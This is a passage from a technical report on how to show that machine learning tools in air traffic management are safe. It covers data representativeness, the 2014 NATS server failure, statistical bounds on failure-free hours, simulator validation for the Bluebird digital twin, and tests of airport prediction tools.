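| Method | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | How samples spread along the main directions of variation | Artificial images widened the coverage of lightning damage but changed the pattern among images of dents |
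| Maximum uncovered patterns | Combinations of attributes with too few samples | Too few recordings of women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents |
| Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool | Wrong labels, duplicates and poor images | Three suspected labelling errors, all false alarms, and some near-duplicate images |
| Feature space characterisation | Where samples lie relative to the boundaries between a model's classes | Inconclusive |
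| A risk checklist from the software trade group BSA | Whether the data resemble the population expected in use | Usable on both speech and ACAS Xu data, but dependent on expert judgement |

Neither principal component analysis nor entropy, a measure of how varied the samples are, worked on the speech data. Neuron coverage, which measures how much of a neural network the data activate, also suited speech poorly.

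The ACAS Xu test shows how much depends on expert judgement. The researchers sorted about 94 million samples by the distance between the two aircraft and labelled everything over 2,000 feet "safe", which put almost 95 per cent of the data in that class. At the average speeds in the data, about 550 and 530 feet per second, two aircraft meeting head-on would cover 2,000 feet in less than two seconds. The researchers attributed this imbalance to their categories rather than the data, and concluded that experts should set the categories before anyone looks at the data. They also examined distance, angle and speed separately, though they acknowledged that a collision depends on all of them together.

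EASA's MLEAP study concluded that a consistent, absolute assessment of completeness or representativeness "remains an open challenge". It found that comparing two data sets was easier and might be more informative. This is encouraging for simulation, because a developer can compare a simulator's output with recordings of live traffic. But Belkacem and colleagues note that an objective estimate requires knowing the true extent and distribution of whatever the data are meant to capture. These may be unknown for rare events.

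Belkacem and colleagues recommend that developers combine several methods, before and after training, and document how they chose them and why they consider the data adequate, so that experts can judge whether the case is sound. After implementing the model, developers should also verify its performance in the target environment and return to the design phase if it drops substantially.

### From data sets to whole environments

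A simulator can be unrepresentative even if its data set meets EASA's definitions. The definition of representativeness compares distributions, so the shuffled day of traffic could meet it. In an operating environment, the tool's next input also depends partly on its last output, but a data set stays the same whatever the tool advises. The data may not capture delays or computer hardware at all, and they capture controllers only through past instructions, given without the tool.

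EASA deals with some of this elsewhere. Its concept paper has a separate chapter on human factors, and its 2026 paper suggests questions that regulators could ask about a whole system, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and whether the expected human role is realistic. These questions are more relevant to judging a simulated environment, but the paper gives no criteria for a satisfactory answer. A developer who wants credit for simulated hours would have to show separately that the timing, traffic responses and controller behaviour match those in real operation, because good data alone do not establish any of these.

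### The UK failure of December 2014

Real service can also be unrepresentative of future use. On 11 December 2014, NATS added military controller roles to the computer system at its Swanwick control centre, which already had some. The next afternoon, both of the servers that send flight data to controllers' workstations failed. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) gives the findings of the official enquiry. Most of the enquiry panel were independent, but it included senior officials from NATS, the CAA and EUROCONTROL.

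The software gave each controller or supervisor role an identifier and could support 193 of them, but a check written in the 1990s used the limit for civil roles, 151. With the new military roles, the number in use reached 153 for the first time. The software made the faulty check only when a workstation entered "Watching Mode", which was left over from early training and which controllers no longer needed, so exceeding 151 did not by itself cause a failure.

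At 14.44 on 12 December, a controller put a workstation into that mode by mistake. The main server built a table with 153 entries, failed the check and shut down, as it was designed to do when data might be unsafe. The backup then processed the same command and shut down too. Controllers kept aircraft safely apart, but airlines cancelled about 150 flights, and NATS estimated that the failure affected up to 230,000 passengers.

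The system had been in service since 2002 and had never lost both servers before. If it ran continuously, it had accumulated more than 100,000 hours, but none of them was evidence about operation with 153 roles. The record stopped being representative when the configuration changed on 11 December, even though the faulty line of code had not changed.

NATS's laboratory tests had a similar limitation. The laboratory had 83 workstations, about half the operational number. Engineers could have tested all 193 roles there, but only artificially, without fully realistic traffic and workloads. They preferred to test with 146, which Walmsley and colleagues call "more representative of the operational set up", but this was five below the faulty limit. Testing with 146 roles was a reasonable way to show that the system could handle an ordinary day, but showing that it could support 193 required a test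 with 193, even if that number would be unusual in service.

The panel did not think that system tests should have found the fault. Trying every combination of workstation modes, at one second each, would take around 100 years, so the panel considered checks on individual software modules more effective. This is a fair point about combinations in general, but NATS had planned the new configuration and could have given it particular attention.

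The accidental button press would have been harder to include. Log analysis after the failure suggested that controllers made this mistake a few times a week, but few people had known about it. A simulation of the new configuration could have exposed the fault only if it had also reproduced that mistake.

A service record is more useful if it lists the conditions in which the system operated as well as the hours, such as the highest number of roles in use or the most aircraft a conflict tool has handled at once. A provider that plans to exceed one of those maximums then knows which part of the claim is not supported by service experience. Simulation may be the only way to gather evidence about that part before the change.

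## How much simulated or real operation a safety claim needs

A run without failure supports only a limited claim about how often the system will fail, even in conditions that the record covers fully. The number of independent cases in the run determines the limit.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose the conflict tool misses a proportion *p* of real conflicts and that each conflict is an independent trial. The chance that it handles *n* conflicts in a row without a miss is

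(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Once this chance falls to 5 per cent, a tool with a miss rate of *p* or worse would probably have missed something already. Engineers then claim a miss rate below *p* at 95 per cent confidence. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To claim fewer than 1 miss in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 conflicts without a miss. A test plan that allows for one miss needs about 4,700.

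This kind of confidence measures how hard it would be for a bad tool to pass the test. It is not the probability that the tool is good, which also depends on what was known about it beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of no failures in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), so the developer needs about 3 / *r* failure-free hours.

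| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | At one site | At twenty comparable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 2 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 170 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 17,000 years |

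A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours is probably the most relevant to machine learning tools, because it matches EASA's limit per flight hour at DAL C, the strictest airborne level in Draft 7 of ED-324. EUROCONTROL once required a year without failure at SWAL 2, which supports a claim of only about 1 failure in 2,900 hours.

### What the bound assumes

The cases must be independent, so replaying the same traffic on many computers adds little evidence. Twenty control centres provide twenty times as much evidence as one only if their traffic and adaptation data are similar enough for a single failure rate to apply to all of them.

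The system must also stay the same throughout, even when the hours take 1.7 years to collect at twenty sites.

Finally, the checks must catch every failure. If they catch only half, the chance of a recorded failure in each case is *p* / 2, and the developer needs 6 / *p* cases instead of 3 / *p*. If nobody knows what share of failures the checks catch, the bound has no definite value.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the bound is weaker than a long record may suggest. The UK flight plan software ran for about 43,000 hours before it failed in August 2023. If it had no similar failure in that time, its record supported only a claim of fewer than one failure per 14,000 hours, or about one every 20 months. The failure surprised its operators, but it was consistent with that bound.

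### The classic limits

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed how far testing falls short of aviation's strictest targets. If the permitted probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, one copy of a system that just meets this target would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average.

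They then examined three ways to shorten the test. The first was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In data from six experimental programs, finding just the last fault that had to be removed would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another approach was to write several versions of a program separately and let them vote, so that the system fails only if two versions fail together. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and do so independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. If joint failures occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and engineers could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Similarly,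 multiplying the conflict tool's miss rate by that of a backup alarm could understate how often both miss a conflict, since both may depend on the same radar data.

The last option was to test faster than real time, which Butler and Finelli found could make testing practical for systems that rarely receive inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to reach their target, while one with a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They doubted that this would help many real-time systems, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone also has to check every answer.

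A flow tool that issues a plan every hour comes closer to this exception than flight controls do. At the London digital twin's top speed of 200 times real time, one machine could simulate 300,000 hours in about nine weeks. Simulation can therefore cover the hours needed for a target of this size in a practical time, provided that automatic checks can judge the plans.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a different route. They asked what an observer with no useful prior knowledge should expect after *t*₀ hours without failure. The chance of a further *t* hours without failure is

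*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 500 is about 95 per cent, which could justify a short trial but not years of unsupervised use. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before the software had an even chance of completing another billion.

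Some real requirements were nearly as demanding. Littlewood and Strigini's examples included the FAA's Advanced Automation System for air traffic control, in which a key computer could be unavailable for no more than three seconds a year.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it operates in, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. When they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Their main doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

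### Situations missing from the simulator

A safety claim for self-driving cars can depend on whether simulated miles count. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reported that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and 10 billion in simulation. A RAND Corporation study had found that a vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Waymo had driven less than a tenth of that distance on public roads, but about 36 times that distance in simulation.

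Simulated cases can't count in full if the simulator omits some of what happens in service. Let *q* be the proportion of real situations that the simulator never produces. If the tool fails in a proportion *a* of the situations the simulator does produce and a proportion *b* of the missing ones, its real failure probability is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

Simulation can lower the bound on *a* as far as anyone likes, but it provides no information about *b*. If nothing else is known about the missing situations, it is safest to assume the tool fails in all of them, so *b* is 1. The bound on real failure then cannot fall below *q*, however long the simulator runs. The table shows this for *q* = 0.001, assuming the simulator reproduces everything else in the right proportions.

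| Failure-free simulated cases | Bound for situations in the simulator | Bound for real operation |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |

Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommended supposing that the system fails whenever a doubtful assumption is false. This is often too pessimistic. If separate evidence showed that the tool failed in at most one in ten of the missing situations, the floor would drop to 1 in 10,000. The evidence might come from real operation, or from a simple fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means.

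The floor severely limits claims stated as a rate over time. On this pessimistic assumption, a claim of 1 in 100,000 hours requires situations missing from the simulator to arise less than once in 100,000 hours. That is about once every eleven years at one site, or once every seven months across twenty sites.

Engineers can estimate *q* by taking a random sample of recorded real situations and checking whether the simulator could have produced each one. If it could have produced all of 3,000, then *q* is below about 1 in 1,000. The system doesn't have to have been running when the recordings were made, so a provider with years of recorded traffic could do this for a new product. This is one of the few ways old data can substitute for a new system's own record. However, the check covers only what the recordings contain, so recordings with no message delays can't reveal that the simulator omits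 them.

### Differences in the mix of situations

A simulator may include every situation but produce some too often. Total variation distance measures the overall mismatch. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in real operation and *S*(*x*) is its probability in the simulator, the distance is

*d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)|.

It ranges from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. No group of situations can differ in total probability by more than *d*, so

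real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + *d*.

The missing-situation bound is closely related. If the simulator leaves out a proportion *q* of real situations and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, *d* equals *q*.

This bound holds only if the system behaves identically in the same situation, whether real or simulated. The description of a situation must therefore cover everything that affects the result, including message timing, sensor errors and what the controller does. In the earlier example of persistent position errors, a simulated encounter and a real one could have the same flight paths but produce different warnings, in which case the bound would not apply to them.

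The distance is also difficult to measure, because no two days of traffic are exactly alike. Engineers have to group situations into categories, which can make the measured distance smaller than the true one but never larger. A small distance between two tables of traffic levels and weather types is therefore weak evidence unless the tool's failure rate in each category is the same in both settings.

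Even a correct distance can give a bound too loose to be useful. In the earlier example of level and climbing aircraft, 90 per cent of simulated conflicts were between level aircraft, against 40 per cent of real ones, so *d* is 0.5. The upper bound on the real miss rate is then just over 50 per cent, although the true rate was 1.24 per cent.

Reweighting gives a much better estimate of the failure rate in service when the real frequency of each situation is known. Engineers weight each simulated failure by *P*(*x*) / *S*(*x*), the situation's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, then add up the weights and divide by the number of simulated cases.

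For example, suppose difficult encounters make up 1 per cent of real conflicts, and a developer raises their share to half of 10,000 simulated ones. The tool misses 50 of the 5,000 difficult conflicts and 5 of the 5,000 ordinary ones. The raw miss rate is 0.55 per cent. Each difficult miss has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary miss has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The corrected rate is

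(50 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) / 10,000 = 0.109 per cent.

The five ordinary misses account for over 90 per cent of this estimate, so the developer should probably simulate more ordinary traffic next. Deliberate over-sampling is more useful for setting an upper limit on how much one danger contributes. If 3,000 difficult conflicts produce no miss, they contribute at most about 1 miss in 100,000 conflicts overall. A random sample would need 300,000 conflicts to include as many difficult ones.

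Reweighting can't make up for a situation the simulator never produces, because *S*(*x*) is then zero and there are no results to multiply. It also carries over any error in the assumed real frequencies, which are hardest to know for rare events. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, raise this concern about earlier work on self-driving cars, whose guarantees can be biased because the real mix of environments is difficult to model.

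### Correcting a simulator with paired cases

Reweighting corrects the mix of situations but not the simulator's mistakes within each one. To check for those mistakes, engineers can run the same case in simulation and in real operation. Shadow operation makes this fairly easy for a ground-based system, because engineers can recreate recorded traffic in the simulator and compare the tool's output there with its live output.

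Suppose the conflict tool's average error in predicting positions five minutes ahead is 0.8 nautical miles over 100,000 simulated flights. On 500 paired flights, the average error is 1.1 miles in reality and 0.9 in the simulator. The simulator understates the error by 0.2 miles, so adding 0.2 to 0.8 gives a corrected estimate of 1.0. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The older method of control variates multiplies the simulated results by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

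The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with *n* pairs and *k* extra simulated cases, the variance of the estimate falls to

1 − ρ²*k* / (*k* + *n*)

of what the *n* real cases would give alone. With unlimited simulation this approaches 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 removes about four fifths of the variance, while one of 0.5 removes only a quarter.

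In the experiments, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995 for a self-driving car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections. There, 138 pairs of real and simulated cases with 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real cases. For a four-legged robot's speed control, the correlation was 0.07, and simulation was almost useless until the researchers trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one. The researchers also used simulations in which other vehicles follow fixed paths to improve estimates from simulations in which vehicles react, which need more computation. In one class of scenario, this roughly halved the number of reactive simulations needed, from 715 to 350. A developer could use replay in the same way to reduce the number of closed-loop exercises.

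Badithela and colleagues used prediction-powered inference to estimate how well a robot arm picks up and places objects. With 60 paired trials, it reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 20 per cent when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and by more than 25 per cent when it was 0.72. In a third test the correlation was about zero, and real trials alone did better. Their confidence intervals remain valid for small samples, whereas the control variate intervals they tested seemed to become less reliable as they added simulations. For a safety claim, the validity of the interval probably matters more than a slight reduction in its width.

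*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to fine robotic manipulation, using 3D reconstructions to create the simulated trial paired with each real one. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) also aims to estimate a fixed system's average real performance from a few real trials and many simulated ones.

Paired cases help much less with rare failures than with averages. The real failure probability is at most the simulated failure probability plus the probability that the simulated and real results disagree. If 3,000 pairs show no disagreement, the failure-free bound limits the disagreement rate to about 1 in 1,000. The bound on the real failure probability then stays near 1 in 1,000, even after a billion simulated runs without a failure.

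But every pair includes a real case. If the tool passed in all 3,000 pairs, those 3,000 real cases alone support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the simulator adds nothing. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000 pairs, and so as many real cases as the developer would need without a simulator. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rare but serious outcomes are critical to validation and outside the scope of their method.

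### Prior belief and conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, simulation helps form an assessor's prior belief about the failure rate, alongside design and verification, and real operation then updates that belief. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below this goal". The assessor then uses the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with those statements.

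Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The assessor is 90 per cent confident, before road testing, that the car is at least a hundred times safer, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of its weight exactly at the goal and the other 10 per cent only just above the claimed limit, where a bad car is hardest to detect. If *c* is the initial confidence, *g* the goal and *p* the claimed limit, confidence after *n* miles without a fatality is

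*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

This approach reaches 95 per cent confidence after 69 million miles, about a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the system meets the goal, it takes 476 million miles.

The same formula applies to the conflict tool. If the claim is 1 failure in 100,000 hours and the goal is 1 in 10 million, an assessor with 90 per cent initial confidence needs about 75,000 real hours, or five months at twenty sites. An assessor with 50 per cent initial confidence needs about 297,000 hours, almost the same as the failure-free bound. An assessor with 95 per cent needs none, because that is already the required confidence.

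Therefore, only a strong belief that the tool meets a goal much stricter than the claim can reduce the real hours needed, and simulated hours alone can't justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulation could justify it if combined with verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. Without evidence about how the tool handles situations missing from the simulation, simulation could support a goal of 1 in 10 million hours only if those situations were rarer than that.

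In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) model the probability that an unmanned aircraft, which follows a runway using a camera and a neural network, is within two metres of the centreline. They fitted the model to data from a commercial flight simulator, so the result describes that simulator's runways. The model's uncertainty rises sharply, as it should, when its inputs differ from the data used to build it.

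### From simulator to control centre

Zhao and colleagues also studied a car that has been tested in one city and is about to enter another, a move that closely resembles going from a simulator to reality. After 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city, the car needs no testing in the second if the assessor is certain that the second is no more dangerous. It needs 19 million miles of testing there if the assessor is 99 per cent confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent confident.

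The table applies their formula to the conflict tool, treating the simulator as the first city. The calculation uses 300,000 simulated hours without failure, 90 per cent initial confidence that the tool fails less than once in 10 million simulated hours, and a claim of 1 failure in 100,000 real hours.

| Confidence that real operation is no more dangerous than the simulator | Failure-free real hours still needed |
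|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 176,000 |
| 90 per cent | 95,000 |
| 95 per cent | 24,000 |
| 99 per cent | None |

More simulation does not make up for doubt about the simulator. With 90 per cent confidence in the comparison, ten times as many simulated hours would raise the real operation required from 95,000 hours to about 118,000. As a run without failures becomes extremely long, it increasingly suggests that the simulator is too easy, which Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". A developer in this position should spend the next month checking the simulator against real traffic instead of running it for longer.

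The 90 or 99 per cent is only an opinion, but a regulator who accepts simulated hours in full implicitly assumes 100 per cent. The calculation makes that judgement explicit, and an assessor who can't defend 99 per cent can see how much a lower figure would weaken the safety claim.

Under conservative inference, a single failure can also greatly reduce confidence. In one case studied by Salako and Muhammad, the assessor sets a minimum for a safety monitor's total failure probability, but not for the separate probabilities of false alarms and missed dangers. If one failure occurs and its type is known, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. Setting a small minimum for each type avoids this. A regulator should therefore agree the prior assumptions with the developer before testing begins, since the developer would be tempted to revise them after a bad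 result.

The method suits staged deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", which conservatively estimates the probability that a system will operate without failure for a limited future period. A provider could approve the conflict tool for the next three months in one sector, then use the results to decide on a longer period. A claim about those three months requires much less evidence than a claim about the tool's whole life.

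### Which claims are within reach

Claims about average performance are the easiest to support. A few hundred paired simulated and real cases can show whether the prediction errors in simulation are close to the real ones. If the two sets of errors are highly correlated, simulation can provide most of the precision in the performance estimate.

A claim of 1 failure in 1,000 conflicts or hours is also realistic. It needs about 3,000 real cases. One control centre could collect these in shadow operation within months if engineers can tell which outputs were wrong. Simulation isn't essential for the overall figure, but it can test particular dangers that those 3,000 cases may not include.

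Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 hours takes two months of operation at twenty comparable sites, or more than three years at one. For a tool used at a single centre and retrained every year, this is probably not achievable without a well-supported prior belief.

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours is close to the lowest that can be demonstrated in practice. A provider would need either many similar sites running an unchanged version for almost two years, or strong evidence from design and verification plus a simulator that omits almost nothing. Counting failure-free hours, real or simulated, cannot demonstrate rates of 1 in 10 million hours or lower. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly says that only relatively modest reliability levels can be justified scientifically.

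Specialists disagree about what to do with this conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, while others defend certification without numbers on the grounds that very low probabilities are impossible to prove. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but recognises that the technique can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are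 often wrong.

The most practical response may be to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines that capped the assumed reliability of safety-critical software at 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed separate protection as well. Similarly, if a conflict tool only supplements an attentive controller and a separate alarm, its provider might need to demonstrate a rate of no more than 1 miss in 1,000. That lower target is justified only while the controller and the alarm can still catch what the tool misses, so the provider also needs evidence that they do.

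## How well simulated results have predicted real ones

The amount of real operation a tool still needs after a long simulation depends on how confident the assessor is that real operation will be no more dangerous than simulated operation. Comparing the two can provide evidence for this. Some comparisons test only the simulator, for example by checking whether simulated aircraft move like real ones. Others test the prediction, by checking whether a system that did well before deployment also did well in use. A safety claim needs the second kind, which is harder to run because the system must already be in use.

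Simulated results can also match real ones on one measure but not on another. Suppose the conflict tool misses 20 of 1,000 conflicts in a simulator, and also misses 20 when the same 1,000 conflicts occur in live traffic. Its average performance is the same in both, but if the 20 missed conflicts are different, the simulator was wrong about which cases fail, and engineers who fix the simulated failures will leave the real ones in place. A simulator that halves every design's miss rate gets the average wrong but still ranks the designs correctly. And agreement over 1,000 conflicts is almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 100,000.

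### How the Bluebird twin generates trajectories

Project Bluebird's digital twin of London's en route airspace replays real tracks outside the sectors under test and simulates the aircraft inside them. The simulation starts from EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a standard model of how each aircraft type performs. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give its equation for the rate of climb or descent:

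dh/dt = [(*T* − Δ*T*) / *T*] × [(*F* − *D*)*V* / *mg*] × *f*(*M*).

Here *F* is thrust, *D* is drag, *V* is speed through the air, *m* is mass and *g* is gravity. The middle term is the energy the aircraft gains or loses each second, divided by its weight. The function *f*(*M*) sets how much of that energy goes into height instead of speed, and the first term corrects for air temperature.

BADA produces a single path for each aircraft type in given conditions. Real paths vary, because aircraft of the same type carry different loads and pilots follow different procedures, and controllers usually have no data on either. For descents, the twin therefore replaces BADA's drag with a learned version that differs from flight to flight:

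*D*(*h*) = *μ*(*h*) + *α*₁*φ*₁(*h*) + *α*₂*φ*₂(*h*) + …

The first term, *μ*(*h*), is the average drag at height *h*. Each *φ* is a typical pattern of departure from that average, which the researchers extracted from recorded flights. Its weight *α* sets how strongly a particular flight follows the pattern. For each new aircraft, the twin draws random weights from a distribution fitted to real flights of that type. It varies airspeed in the same way, and in a climb it varies thrust instead of drag. Setting every weight to zero gives the most likely path. BADA's energy equation still applies, which keeps the random paths physically plausible.

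The twin does not yet support holding patterns or conditional instructions, such as a speed to adopt 12 miles before a waypoint. It also treats an instruction to fly at or above a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

The twin also simulates realistic traffic more slowly than its top speed. Pepper and colleagues report that only the simplest scenarios reach 200 times real time. A single sector runs at about 50 times, and the whole centre at about 10. At those speeds, one machine would need about eight months to simulate 300,000 hours of one sector, and more than three years for the whole centre.

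### Two checks of the twin

One check compared the twin with the simulator at NATS's training college, because the twin has to reproduce the college's exercises for Machine Basic Training. The researchers used 31 exercises, each of which trainees had run 32 times. For each run, they started the twin from the college's log, issued the trainee's instructions at the same moments, and measured every six seconds how far each simulated aircraft was from its logged position. College instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors were well below both thresholds in all 31 exercises.

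These thresholds are half the usual separation minima of five miles and 1,000 feet. Each average covers every aircraft, moment and run of an exercise, so it could hide individual errors above the threshold. If nine aircraft matched exactly and the tenth was ten miles off, the average error would be one mile. The check is good evidence that the twin can stand in for the college's simulator, but it does not involve real traffic.

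Pepper and colleagues took a week of recorded traffic from July 2019, started each simulated aircraft from its real position and instructions, and compared its most likely path with what the real aircraft did. They reported results for descending Boeing 737-800s because this is the most common type in the airspace and descent is the hardest phase to model. The average error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for BADA.

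This is a substantial improvement, but a steady error of 566 feet per minute would still use up the 1,000-foot minimum in less than two minutes. The test may also have been fairly easy. The week fell within July to September 2019, the same period as the model's training data, so the result shows little about winter or later years. The researchers also used a reconstruction of the wind based on later data, whereas a live tool would have only a forecast.

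A simulator for testing conflict tools needs to produce slow and fast descents about as often as they occur in service, but it does not need to predict every flight. Keane and colleagues report two measures of how closely the spread of simulated flights matches the real one, using 737-800 descents that they kept out of the training data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the shares of real and simulated flights that fall below any given value. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount the simulated values would have to shift to match the real ones. In the table, the changeover height is the height at which pilots switch between flying at a fixed Mach number and at a fixed airspeed.

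| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed above the changeover height | 0.159 | 2.7 knots |
| Airspeed below it | 0.149 | 4.5 knots |
| Rate of descent above it | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent below it | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to the bottom of the descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The last row means that, at some point after the start of descent, the share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending differed from the real share by about 16 percentage points. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these distances. For now, they rely on whether the distributions look similar and whether the model is improving.

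Total variation distance bounds the gap between simulated and real failure probabilities, and it is never smaller than the KS distance. For these descents, the bound therefore allows a real failure probability at least 16 percentage points above the simulated one, which is far too loose for a safety claim. These figures cannot establish that the gap for a conflict tool is tiny, although it may be.

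Both checks test the simulator. Until Bluebird's agents work on live traffic, nobody can say whether an agent's grades in the twin predict its performance in service.

### Airport tools tested on recorded data

Airports are a more promising source of that kind of evidence, because engineers can check the predictions of their machine learning tools within minutes. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, by De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, describes three such tools from work that EUROCONTROL led in a European research programme. One shows controllers how far apart to space arriving aircraft in the prevailing wind. Another displays a countdown to the earliest safe take-off clearance. The third uses laser measurements of the wakes behind earlier arrivals to determine when aircraft can safely follow each other more closely.

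The arrival tool predicts how long each aircraft will take to reach the runway, then adds a buffer. The service provider chooses how often the resulting spacing may be too small. If it accepts 2 per cent, a second model sets the buffer to be large enough in 98 per cent of cases. Engineers then check the error rate on separate recorded data for each airline, aircraft type, runway and wind condition. Where the data do not support the accepted rate, the tool uses a more cautious rule. Because the engineers check airline and aircraft type separately, a rare combination of the two could still exceed the accepted rate.

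The researchers tested all three tools on recorded traffic not used for training. They also gave the arrival tool artificial inputs, including very rare events, and compared its output with that of a simpler model that experts could explain. The work stops before deployment and does not cover live monitoring, so it provides no in-service error rates to compare with these test results.

Those rates matter particularly because a replay cannot test whether pilots fly differently when the aircraft ahead is closer. To test the arrival tool, the researchers took approaches that pilots flew without it and calculated what the spacing would have been if controllers had followed its advice. This calculation assumes that pilots will fly the same way at the closer spacing.

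A comparison would not take long for an error this common. With 5,000 arrivals, chance alone would usually move an observed rate of 2 per cent by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Dallas-Fort Worth, one of the busiest US airports, handles that many arrivals in about six days.

Newer work has the same gap. *Prediction of Arrival Runway Occupancy Time and Exit Taxiway Using ADS-B Trajectories* (Hänggi, Waltert and Wilde, 2026) reports on models trained on the positions that aircraft broadcast in 2024 and 2025. The models predicted the correct runway exit 79.4 per cent of the time, and predicted how long an aircraft would occupy the runway with an average error of 3.95 seconds. The paper concludes that such models could help controllers reduce the spacing between arrivals. These results come from recorded flights, so they do not show whether the errors would change if controllers used the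 models to reduce spacing.

### NASA's surface model in use

*Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, by Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, describes a set of models that predict which runway each aircraft will use, how long it will taxi and when it will land. The models replaced maps and rules that engineers had to build by hand for each airport. NASA measured the models in live operation by running the old and new systems side by side from 29 April to 16 September 2022. At Dallas-Fort Worth, the comparison covered 127,898 departures and 126,721 arrivals, although the take-off times come from one airline's flights.

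| Measure at Dallas-Fort Worth | Machine learning | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct departure runway | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Correct arrival runway | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Landing time within two minutes | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Take-off time within five minutes | 63.7% | 62.5% |

The new system's result in the first row is better than it looks, because controllers entered their own plan for departure runways into the older system. The machine learning model therefore came within one percentage point of the people making the decision.

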